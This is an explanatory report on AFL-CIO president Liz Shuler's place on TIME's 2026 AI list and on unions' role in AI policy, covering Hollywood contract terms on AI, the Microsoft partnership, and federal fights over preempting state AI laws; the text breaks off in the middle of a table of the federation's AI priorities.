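# Liz Shuler on TIME's 2026 list of the most influential people in AI, and organized labor's part in AI policy

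## TIME's profile of Liz Shuler and the case it makes

Liz Shuler is the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. On August 27, 2026, TIME magazine named her to the TIME100 AI, its annual list of the 100 people its editors consider most influential in artificial intelligence. Many of the others run AI companies or supply them with chips and data centers, but Shuler's entry is about politics. TIME's *Liz Shuler* (2026), a five-paragraph profile by the journalist Steve Friess, describes a plan to make AI regulation a central issue in American elections. Friess writes that the pressure "seems to be working."

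That is a large claim for a short article. Testing it requires knowing what sort of organization Shuler heads, because the AFL-CIO does not act alone in much of the work Friess credits to it.

### The AFL-CIO and its president

The AFL-CIO was formed in 1955, when the American Federation of Labor merged with the Congress of Industrial Organizations. It is a federation of 65 unions that together represent nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). These unions, called affiliates, represent workers ranging from teachers and electricians to film actors. Each affiliate keeps its own leaders, contracts and political positions, pays the federation a fee per member, and may leave. The Service Employees International Union, one of the largest unions in the country, left in 2005 and rejoined in 2025.

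The AFL-CIO's affiliates and their local branches do nearly all the collective bargaining, which is negotiation with an employer over a binding contract on pay and working conditions. When a contract limits how a film studio or hospital may use AI, an affiliate won that limit, though the federation may have helped with research, staff or publicity.

The AFL-CIO also charters a federation in each state, which brings together the affiliates' local branches, lobbies the legislature and endorses candidates for state office. The California Federation of Labor Unions is the most relevant to TIME's profile. It elects its own leaders and draws up its own list of bills each year.

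The president runs the national staff, chairs an executive council made up mostly of affiliates' leaders, and speaks for the federation in Congress and the press. Convention delegates elect the president every four years. The president cannot call a strike, sign a contract for an affiliate or make one endorse a candidate, so most of the job is persuasion. The federation can expel a union, as it did the Teamsters in 1957 over corruption, but it then loses that union's members and money.

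Shuler came up through the electrical workers' union in Oregon and became the AFL-CIO's secretary-treasurer, its second-ranking officer, in 2009. She became president in August 2021, after Richard Trumka died in office, and is the first woman to hold the post, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Elizabeth Shuler*. The biography lists her main subjects as the future of work, clean energy, workforce training, and the advancement of women and young workers. She also chaired the board of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, according to its *EPI congratulates Liz Shuler on her election as AFL-CIO president*. Her second full term began in June 2026. The title of a Fortune interview from that month, *Can unions power the AI economy?*, suggests that interviewers were by then turning to her about AI. In it, Brady (2026) reported that Shuler thinks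 unions can power the AI economy.

### What the profile claims

Friess begins in February 2026, when labor leaders warned Gavin Newsom, California's governor, that he could lose their support in any 2028 run for the Democratic presidential nomination if he opposed AI regulation. Friess links to the Los Angeles Times's coverage of the warning. He calls it "the opening salvo" in Shuler's "plot" to push AI to the center of politics, but that is his interpretation. In the remarks he quotes, Shuler doesn't mention California or describe a plan that started there.

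The dating is doubtful in any case. On August 29, 2023, two and a half years before the supposed opening, Shuler called on the labor movement to lead the fight against AI job losses. She was speaking at the federation's headquarters in Washington, while screenwriters and actors were both on strike. "We feel afraid that technology is going to make us earn less," she said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023). In its release on the February news conference in California, the AFL-CIO said the event followed an AI summit held by the state federation, and described that summit as part of a nationwide effort already under way.

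Friess's claim holds up better if "opening salvo" means the start of the electoral phase, for which February is a defensible date. In 2023 Shuler was telling unions to take AI seriously, while in 2026 she and other labor leaders addressed a politician and included a threat. The national campaign followed in April, when Shuler told the National Press Club in Washington that unregulated AI was the biggest threat to working people in their lifetime. *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says* (Ryan, 2026) reported the plan for the November congressional elections the same day.

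Shuler explained the reasoning behind the plan at that event. "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will," she said, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. On this view, unions already know what laws they want, but lawmakers lack a reason to pass them. The plan is meant to use elections to give them one. Unions offer candidates endorsements, money and volunteers, and make that help depend on a candidate's position on AI. A large union turnout then shows the candidate how valuable the help was. The plan can fail at any of these steps, and Friess's next two claims concern making help depend on AI positions and turning out union voters.

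He starts with turnout, writing that Shuler wants 16 million union members to vote in the midterms, 2 million more than in 2022. That is more than the whole workforce that the AFL-CIO's affiliates represent, so the number must include other people, perhaps members of unions outside the federation or retired members. He does not say who they are.

Friess then writes that Shuler "hopes" the turnout will make responses to AI-related job losses a litmus test, meaning a single issue on which a candidate must satisfy the unions to get their support. His paraphrase is narrower than what the federation has asked for elsewhere. According to the AFL-CIO release, Shuler and the other leaders said in California that any candidate who wants working people's support must back "sensible AI guardrails," which cover much more than layoffs. Broadband Breakfast reported that in April Shuler listed safety and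 privacy alongside job security as things that AI puts at risk.

The difference matters because a politician could pass only one of the tests. A governor might respond to job losses by paying for retraining and collecting figures on layoffs, but still veto a bill that limits employers' use of software to watch, score or dismiss workers.

Someone would also have to enforce either test, and Shuler has little power to do that herself because affiliates and state federations make many of the endorsements candidates care about. To apply a litmus test seriously, they would have to withhold support from a candidate who is sound on wages and union rights but weak on AI, which might help an opponent who is worse on all three. Shuler said in April that she would press both parties, which makes the threat more believable in principle, but unions would have to actually refuse a candidate to show that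 they mean it.

The profile's next claim, that the warning worked, is its weakest. Friess writes that less than four months after the warning, Newsom signed a "first-of-its-kind" executive order on workforce disruption from AI. The order and its timing are facts, but Friess only infers from the timing that union pressure produced the order, and he acknowledges this by writing "seems." He quotes nobody from the governor's office, and nobody in labor who says the unions asked for this order. Newsom was also thinking about a presidential run, which gave him his own reasons to be seen acting on AI and jobs.

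The order also doesn't match what the unions demanded. They had warned Newsom about his opposition to regulating AI. As Friess describes it, the order tells state agencies to develop policies, gather data and look for early signs of disruption. Nothing in that description restricts private employers, so Newsom could sign such an order and still oppose the regulation the unions wanted. The order may still be a concession, since a politician who fears a group often starts with a small one. It would then be evidence that Newsom was listening, but Friess's sentence implies more than that.

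The rest of the profile is in Shuler's own words. She says that without coalitions "to fight Big Tech and the billionaires," seven people will end up running the world with no check on them. She does not name the seven, and the line is best taken as rhetoric. Her closing statement is more careful. She tells Friess, "We are not anti-technology," and says she opposes AI without regulation. She said much the same in April, when she told the National Press Club audience that labor was "anti-greed," and in the 2023 speech she also wanted the technology to make work easier and better. So this is a settled position, and she did not soften it for a magazine. Judging whether it describes how unions behave would require cases where unions accepted AI on stated terms and cases where they tried to keep it out altogether.

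### How TIME chose the list

TIME has published the TIME100 AI every year since 2023. In a letter, editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs called the first list "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI's development (Princeton University, *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians*, 2023). For the 2026 list, he said that a senior editor, Ayesha Javed, spent months with TIME's journalists and contributors looking for 100 people who "best represent the year's key storylines" and who, in the editors' opinion, have the most influence over them (Gizmodo, *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?*). In 2025 TIME also said that its staff had asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for recommendations.

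Jacobs's wording contains two standards, which are having influence and representing a story that the editors think defined the year. A person can meet the second well before meeting the first. Shuler easily meets the second, because a union president threatening to withhold support from a likely presidential candidate over AI makes a good story whether or not the threat works.

TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) sorts its honorees into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The 100 people share 95 entries because a few colleagues appear together. Leaders are mostly chief executives, with exceptions such as A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times. Innovators are mostly founders of younger companies, along with a few researchers and filmmakers. Shuler is in neither group, and her own page gives no category, so she must be a Shaper or a Thinker, more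 likely a Shaper. The Shapers include Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the United Nations' telecommunications agency, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who co-founded a group that campaigns for artists' interests in AI. Senator Bernie Sanders is also a Shaper, according to Вильтовский, in *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, a report for the Russian site Lifehacker. The Thinkers named in that report are a scientist, a YouTube presenter and a writer.

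Jacobs seems to have grouped Shuler with Sanders and Gordon-Levitt in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026), the letter that accompanied the list. According to an essay on the site The State of AI, the letter describes a growing coalition of politicians and advocates who warn about where AI is heading, and names these three as examples. The letter's tone had changed since the year before, when Jacobs wrote in TIME (2025) that it was too soon to tell whether the surge in AI spending was for better or worse. In 2026 he called the field "explosive and divisive," according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026).

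The word "coalition" overstates how much Sanders, Gordon-Levitt and Shuler agree. Sanders told TIME that he wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gordon-Levitt wants protections for creators and more say for artists and the public. Shuler wants rules on how employers use AI, and says she sees its promise. They may well support the same bills and distrust the same companies, but a worker with a strong contract on AI could be content with a technology that Sanders would stop.

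### Whether institutional critics are new

The State of AI argues that critics with institutions behind them are new to the list, and that the skeptics on the 2023 list were researchers "worrying in public." They included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, then a graduate student there, both well known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI.

The change came earlier than 2026, however. In 2024 TIME included two union leaders. Becky Pringle was then president of the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union in the United States, an institution with around three million members that is outside the AFL-CIO. Kauna Malgwi chaired the Nigerian chapter of a union for content moderators, who screen disturbing material for technology companies.

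Job loss, the theme of Shuler's entry, had already appeared on the 2025 list in the entry for Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. Two months before that list came out, Murphy published an essay accusing the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people that could end in mass job loss. He wrote that the companies were racing to release "job-killing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, contrasted this with the view of OpenAI and the Trump administration that the government should tread lightly on regulation.

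TIME's editor does seem to have given these people more weight in 2026. Pringle and Malgwi each had an entry among a hundred. Shuler had an entry and, if the summary of the letter is accurate, was also one of three examples in the editor's account of the year.

### Objections to the list

The same essay argues that "influential" covers too many different things. Liang Mong Song, who helps run the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, is on the list because his decisions limit which chips China can make. Paris Hilton is on it, the writer says, because a great many people hear what she says. This is a little unfair to Hilton, since Gizmodo noted that TIME included her for her campaign against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. But the complaint is sound, and it applies to Shuler. She decides nothing about how companies build AI and very little about how any employer uses it. Any influence she has lies in changing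 what lawmakers and affiliates do, so the only way to establish it is to look at what they did.

A second complaint is that if TIME asks established people in the field for recommendations, their answers partly reflect whom the field would like to see recognized. That probably explains little about Shuler's inclusion, since technology executives are unlikely to nominate somebody who promises to fight Big Tech. The editors' interest in storylines is a simpler explanation.

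Deloitte was the main sponsor of the 2026 list, with Booking.com and Cognizant as partners, and executives from all three were due to speak alongside some of the honorees at a TIME dinner in San Francisco on September 14. The State of AI reports no sign that sponsors affected the choice of names. It argues that TIME has built a business on gathering the AI industry at events, and that the list draws people to them. Deloitte and Cognizant sell AI services to employers, so even if sponsors had a say, they probably wouldn't use it to get the president of the AFL-CIO on the list.

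The loudest objection to the list was that it left out prominent AI figures. Jensen Huang, who had been on all three earlier lists, was missing. He runs Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI systems and whose quarterly revenue had just reached $96.2 billion. Nvidia's only representative in 2026 was its head of sustainability, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list*. Lisa Su, who runs the rival chipmaker AMD, was also absent, as were Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind. Eight months earlier, TIME had included all four in the group of AI figures it named Person of the Year. Fortune's *Time names the architects of AI* (2025) describes a cover image that shows them together on a steel beam.

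Gizmodo's writer attributed the omissions to a taste for pop culture over the companies that supply the industry, but the list includes the heads of Broadcom, Micron, Cerebras and CoreWeave, which all supply chips or computing power. A better guess is that TIME preferred new names. It summarized Jacobs's 2026 letter as offering "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders." That cannot be the whole explanation, since Sam Altman and Elon Musk returned. But it does mean that the list can't be read as a ranking, or as evidence that Shuler has more influence over AI than Huang.

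Union members read a different case for her inclusion in The School Leader's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler Named to TIME’s Fourth Annual List*, posted on a local union's website. It puts collective bargaining first, saying that under Shuler's leadership unions "have won key protections in union contracts" on the use of AI at work. Progress on AI policy in Congress and the state legislatures comes second. It also quotes Shuler as saying that the recognition belongs to every worker fighting for a fair and safe job. Friess mentions no contracts. He offers as proof of success an executive order that, by his own description, does not bind employers the way a contract does.

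## 2021 to 2024: A company partnership and union contracts on AI

Under US labor law, a private employer whose workers have a union must bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions. The employer doesn't have to agree to anything, but the union can strike, and any contract they sign is binding. Unions can therefore limit how an employer uses AI without new legislation. They can also try to influence the technology earlier by advising the companies that build it. The AFL-CIO has done more of the advising, since its member unions do the bargaining.

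### The Technology Institute

The federation does this work mainly through the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a nonprofit it launched in early 2021. In 2019, a commission of union leaders on the future of work had recommended creating it. Its job advertisement *Policy Advisor on Industrial and Tech Policy* (2023) describes the institute's purpose as bringing workers and unions into technology development and innovation policy.

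In a release on a later AI initiative, the AFL-CIO credited Shuler with creating the institute, which opened while Trumka was still president. SAG-AFTRA (2021), the union of film and television actors, mentioned the institute's "recent launch" in a notice for an event on February 19, 2021, six months before Shuler succeeded him. She may well have led the project as secretary-treasurer, but a commission had recommended it.

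The institute can't bargain or strike, so its influence depends on expertise and access. In February 2026 the federation named Lauren McFerran the institute's executive director (Smith, 2026, *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*). McFerran had chaired the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections and rules on unfair labor practices. Her background is more in law than in technology, which suggests that the federation expects much of the institute's work to be about rules.

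### The agreement with Microsoft

On December 11, 2023, the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership on AI. Shuler later told Brady that it came about after she met Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the two found common ground on preparing workers for new technology. The announcement (Microsoft, 2023) covers training, product design, public policy and union organizing.

Microsoft promised training sessions for labor leaders and workers starting in the winter of 2024, along with online material and workshops for particular occupations through 2026. It also promised to host summits where workers and union leaders would meet the people developing its AI products. The announcement describes these as discussions "intended to co-design" technology around workers' needs.

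In the narrower policy section, the partners agreed to support apprenticeships, funding for career and technical education, and other help for workers who need new skills. The section does not commit Microsoft to support restrictions on employers, such as limits on monitoring staff or on using software to decide whom to fire.

Two survey results in the announcement hint at how differently the partners saw AI. The AFL-CIO's polling had found that 70% of workers worried about AI replacing them, while a Microsoft study had found that 70% would hand as much work as possible to AI to lighten their load. These findings are compatible, because people may want AI to do the tedious parts of their job and still fear losing the job.

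The organizing section may matter most. It contains a framework for neutrality agreements, in which an employer promises not to campaign against its workers forming a union. Such promises are valuable because American employers spent about $1.7 billion on those campaigns in 2025, according to the figure Brady cites. The Communications Workers of America, an AFL-CIO affiliate, already had a neutrality agreement with Microsoft for video game workers at Activision and ZeniMax. The new framework was for future organizing by any affiliate.

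Davalos and Eidelson (2023), in *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI*, called these terms a "template," which suggests that a union would still have to reach its own agreement with Microsoft before the company had any specific obligations to it. Courts can enforce a signed neutrality agreement, so the neutrality terms could become binding on Microsoft, depending on what the parties signed. The announcement doesn't separate binding terms from statements of intent. The training and summits come with no budget, penalty or complaint procedure, so they appear to depend on goodwill.

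Workers' advice at a summit isn't binding either. Microsoft could listen to a warehouse worker's objections and ship the product unchanged. But if it acted on them, the effect could reach further than a contract with one employer, because Microsoft sells software to employers that have never dealt with a union.

There is little evidence of results by 2026. In June, two and a half years into the partnership, Shuler told Brady that the partners were working together in areas such as training and policies for responsible AI. In the published interview, she did not name a product that workers had changed or say how many people had been trained.

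In the same interview, published in a newsletter for chief executives, Shuler urged other companies to do likewise. She said business could introduce AI "pedal to the metal, slash and burn," or it could "get workers in the lab" and develop the technology with the people who do the work. She argued that nobody understands a workplace better than they do. She also cited the offshoring of American manufacturing, which she said went ahead without a plan or any say for workers and left them behind.

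This is a sensible appeal to an executive who wants a tool that works, because software designed by people who have never done a job often fails on details that anyone in that job could have pointed out. It is a weaker appeal to an executive who wants fewer employees. A worker who explains a task to engineers may be helping them automate it, and working with the lab gives that worker no say over what the company does next. Some union members object to working with AI companies at all. A contract can address part of this problem by setting conditions on the employer's use of the technology once it exists.

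### What the writers won in 2023

The best-known union contracts on AI came out of two Hollywood strikes in 2023. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck from May to September, and SAG-AFTRA from July to November. Both unions were bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the major studios and streaming services.

The AFL-CIO can claim only part of the credit. SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, calls itself "a proud affiliate" of the federation. The WGA is two unions that bargain together. WGA East is on the Pennsylvania AFL-CIO's *National/International Unions* list, and its *The 2026 AFL-CIO Constitutional Convention* (2026) includes an account by its delegates to the federation's June convention. WGA West, based in Los Angeles, is independent of the federation.

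The writers worried that a studio could have a chatbot produce a rough script, then hire a writer to fix it and pay only the smaller fee for a rewrite. The writer might also lose credit for the story, and with it some later income. The contract blocks this by establishing that AI can't be a credited writer and that its output can't count as source material, as Fortune (2023) reported when the deal was awaiting ratification. If a company gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay, it must treat and pay that person as the first writer, according to WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence*.

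The company must also disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. These rules don't forbid studios to generate scripts, but they remove much of the saving that would have made doing so attractive.

The contract did not settle whether companies may use guild members' scripts to train AI. The guild reserved the right to argue that they may not, but the studios did not agree to this. The studios did promise to meet with the guild to discuss how they were using AI.

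### A studio that wants a digital replica

Actors also worried that a studio might copy them. Much of the AI language in their 2023 contract concerns digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains the rules to members, and an invented example shows how the rules fit together.

Suppose that in 2025 a studio hired an actor for a film at $2,000 a day, above the union minimum, and wanted to scan the actor and use the replica in two scenes the actor would not perform. The studio had to give notice at least 48 hours before the scan, or at the time of hiring if that came later. The actor had to separately sign or initial a conspicuous clause, so the studio couldn't hide the request in standard terms. If the scan fell on a day with no other paid work, the studio owed the actor a full day's pay of $2,000.

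Next the studio needed consent for the scenes themselves, and had to give a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica would do. It then had to estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have spent filming them in person. If the estimate was three days, the actor earned another $6,000. The actor also received residuals, the payments performers get when a film is reused, on the same basis as for work done in person.

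The total came to $8,000, so the studio saved little on this actor's pay by using a replica, though it might still have saved on crews and locations. An actor on a different kind of deal could have earned nothing extra. Some television performers, for instance, get a fixed fee that covers more days than they work, and the contract counts the replica's scenes toward those days.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains that the studio would own the scan but would need the actor's fresh consent to use the replica in another film, such as an unplanned sequel. The fee for the second film was negotiable but couldn't be less than the union's daily minimum. For a planned series such as a trilogy, the studio could ask for consent to all the films at the start if it identified them, described the use and employed the actor on each one.

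The contract also set how many background actors, the extras in crowd scenes, a production had to hire on union terms, and replicas could not fill those places. A studio that used an extra's replica in a principal role had to pay the rate for a principal role.

These protections are weakest when a producer first asks to scan an actor. SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned. The union's answer was that producers had made scanning a condition of employment before, and that actors would now at least know in advance. An actor with three lines in one episode would probably lose the part by refusing a scan, but a star probably wouldn't.

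### How unions enforce the terms

If the studio in the example had used the replica in a sequel without asking, the union could have filed a grievance, a formal complaint that an employer has broken the contract. The actor would not have needed to sue. If the two sides can't settle a grievance, it can go to an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling binds both. The writers' contract works similarly, and the WGA's published text lists the arbitrators for Los Angeles and New York.

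This is usually faster than waiting for a government agency to act, and the union decides which cases to pursue. But the union first has to learn of a possible violation, which makes the disclosure terms important. A writer may not be able to tell that a studio's outline came from a chatbot, and an actor may never see a foreign version of a film. The WGA also kept its right under federal labor law to ask companies for information it needs to enforce the AI article.

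### What changed in 2026

Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and neither union went on strike. Writers ratified theirs in April with 90.38% in favor, according to the WGA (2026). Actors ratified theirs on June 4 with more than 91% in favor, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Each contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, so the AI terms have to last until the spring and summer of 2030.

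The writers kept everything from 2023 and added little. Their main concern this time was health insurance, and the WGA projected that the deal would add at least $321 million in contributions to its health fund. A union bargains over all its issues together, and a health fund in trouble can easily take priority over AI.

Their one new AI term deals with the question left open in 2023. A company that licenses writers' scripts for training AI must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the license. The term applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the license and uses the scripts to train a commercial system that is open to the public. A studio training its own private model on scripts it owns would not trigger it. WGA's *Know Your Rights*, the guild's page for members, refers to notice "including any remuneration for writers," which is easy to misread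 as a guarantee of payment. The contract only obliges the company to discuss payment, "if any."

The actors got a similar clause on licensing and a good deal more on replicas. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes. Several close gaps that SAG-AFTRA had acknowledged in its bulletin of July 2024:

| Situation | Under the 2023 contract | Under the 2026 contract |
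|---|---|---|
| A strike begins after an actor has consented to a replica | The studio could still use it within the terms of that consent | The studio may not use it where consent is required and the actor could refuse to work |
| Storage of replicas | No specific terms | The studio must limit access and take reasonable steps to protect them |
| The studio sells a replica | The buyer needed the actor's consent for any new use | The original studio also stays responsible, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the contract's terms in writing |
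| Dubbing a performance into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Using a replica made outside the production | Consent needed, but no minimum fee | The union's daily minimum applies, with residuals |

The studio in the example would also now need an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan the actor, though it wouldn't have to volunteer it. The rules now also cover replicas made from ordinary footage, which studios can use to copy someone without a scanner.

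The harder fight was over synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look like real people but don't resemble any recognizable actor, so there is nobody to ask for consent. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress." In 2023 the studios agreed only to notify the union before using a synthetic performer and to bargain over it. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a payment equal to what a human actor would have earned, an idea known as the "Tilly Tax." The studios refused to consider it, saying they weren't using synthetic performers yet, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

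They agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer would have to show that value compared with both a real actor and a replica of one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the comparison with replicas greatly narrows the use of synthetics, because the two technologies can do almost the same things, and the actor behind a replica must consent and be paid. If the union and producer disagree, an arbitrator can award more than the actor's lost wages.

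The contract doesn't define "significant additional value." The obvious dispute is whether saving money counts. The union has the better reading, that it doesn't, because the value has to go to the film and a lower budget doesn't make a film better, but an arbitrator could disagree. Crabtree-Ireland argued that companies feel the same uncertainty, and that it "is itself a deterrent." He is probably right while synthetic performers are rare and a dispute could hold up production for a month. The deterrent will be less reliable if synthetic performers become cheap enough that a studio is willing to risk losing an arbitration.

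The same union had won better terms from advertisers a year earlier. According to SAG-AFTRA, its 2025 contract for commercials forbids using performers' data to train AI without their consent, and sets a fee of one and a half times the normal session rate when a replica generates a performance. It also includes terms meant to remove the financial advantage of synthetic performers, roughly what the studios would not accept. The contents of an AI clause therefore depend heavily on which employers the union is bargaining with and what else it needs that year.

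### How far contracts reach

When the writers settled in 2023, Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology at Babson College, told Fortune that he hoped their deal would become a model for other creative industries. Few workers have the bargaining power to copy it. Hollywood's unions represent most of the people the big studios want to hire, they bargain with those studios as a group, and they had just shown that they could stop production for months.

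In 2025, 10.0% of American wage and salary workers were union members, half the rate of 1983, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector. Union contracts also cover some workers who haven't joined, which brings the share with union representation to 11.2%, or 16.5 million workers. Even if every union contract in the country had an AI clause, those clauses would cover no more than that share.

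The bureau counted 14.7 million employed union members nationwide, in and outside the AFL-CIO, so Shuler's target of 16 million midterm voters must include retirees or other people outside that count.

Union coverage is lowest in some of the industries where AI is most useful to employers. The membership rate was 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services, where much of the work is writing, analysis and record handling. Neutrality agreements could raise those rates over time, but only at companies willing to sign them, and workers would still have to organize and win a contract. For now, about 130 million wage and salary workers have no union to bargain for them, so enforceable limits on how their employers use AI have to come mainly from the law.

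## 2025: Federal and state fights over AI laws

Most workers have no union contract, so the AFL-CIO had good reason to put more effort into legislation. In the summer of 2025 it formed a task force of its state federations to press for AI laws, with Lorena Gonzalez of California and Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts as co-chairs.

The federation looked to the states partly because it expected little from Washington. In an AFL-CIO release that October, Lynch said the Trump administration had given technology executives a "green light," which made it critical for states and workplaces to "draw the line." According to the release, all 50 states had already introduced measures on AI and around 40 had passed some. But Congress can override state laws, and in 2025 it nearly blocked most of those on AI.

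### The moratorium in Congress

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so when Congress has the power to regulate something, it can also stop the states from regulating it. Congress often replaces the states' rules with its own, but the moratorium it considered in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting any federal rules. Union contracts would presumably have survived, since they are private agreements, but workers without one would have lost their best prospect of protection, which was state law.

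The House passed the moratorium as part of President Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill. Republicans were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern spending or revenue. The Senate's version therefore tied the ten-year pause to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

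The moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Microsoft backed this ban on the kind of state laws the AFL-CIO wanted, although the two had been partners for a year and a half.

Unions, including the AFL-CIO, lobbied against the moratorium as part of a much larger opposition. Governors of both parties had criticized it for weeks, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Consumer groups had their members call senators. A few Republican senators objected that the moratorium would endanger jobs, let deepfakes spread and infringe on states' rights, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

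One of those Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, decided the outcome. Over the last weekend of June she agreed on a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. By the end of Monday she had abandoned it and was sponsoring an amendment with Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30 the next morning, July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

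Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted for the amendment once the moratorium was clearly going to lose. The margin also makes the unions' contribution hard to measure, because the moratorium could have failed without them. The AFL-CIO's October release did not claim the vote as a victory.

### Trump's order and what followed

Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried and failed to add it to the annual defense bill. The White House then turned to an executive order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Trump signed it on December 11, 2025.

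A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore took an indirect approach. It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants, and Trump's advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

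That draft was supposed to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The last exemption might cover limits on how a state uses AI to manage its own employees. The draft had no exemption for laws that protect employees of private companies. ZwillGen expected the administration to target requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency, which are common in bills on AI at work.

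In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that Congress would find it incredibly hard to pass anything like it, even under Republican control. Two drafts followed, and unlike the 2025 moratorium, both offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

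Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft on June 4. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A law on how employers use AI might have survived that wording, because it targets use rather than development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe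 models* (2026).

The order had little visible effect at first. Six months after Trump signed it, the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By July, Colorado had repealed the one law the order criticized by name, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination," as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," the creation of fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing, which was a smaller step than suing the state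 itself.

In early December 2026 there was still no federal law broadly preempting state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the election could bring a federal standard. That might not suit the unions, because a federal standard could replace strong state laws with weak national ones instead of protecting workers everywhere. Trahan's part in the June draft shows that some Democrats will give up state laws in exchange for federal rules they support.

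### What the AFL-CIO asked for

The AFL-CIO published its own program, the Workers First Initiative on AI, on October 15, 2025. The four-page *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) sets out the program's eight priorities for employers and lawmakers. It doesn't separate demands that need a law from those unions could win in a contract, and many could be pursued both ways.

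| Priority | Main demands | New law or bargaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Labor rights | Negotiation over new technology; notice, income support and retraining when jobs go; no use of AI to stop workers organizing | Bargaining where there is a union; law for notice and support elsewhere, and for stronger enforcement |
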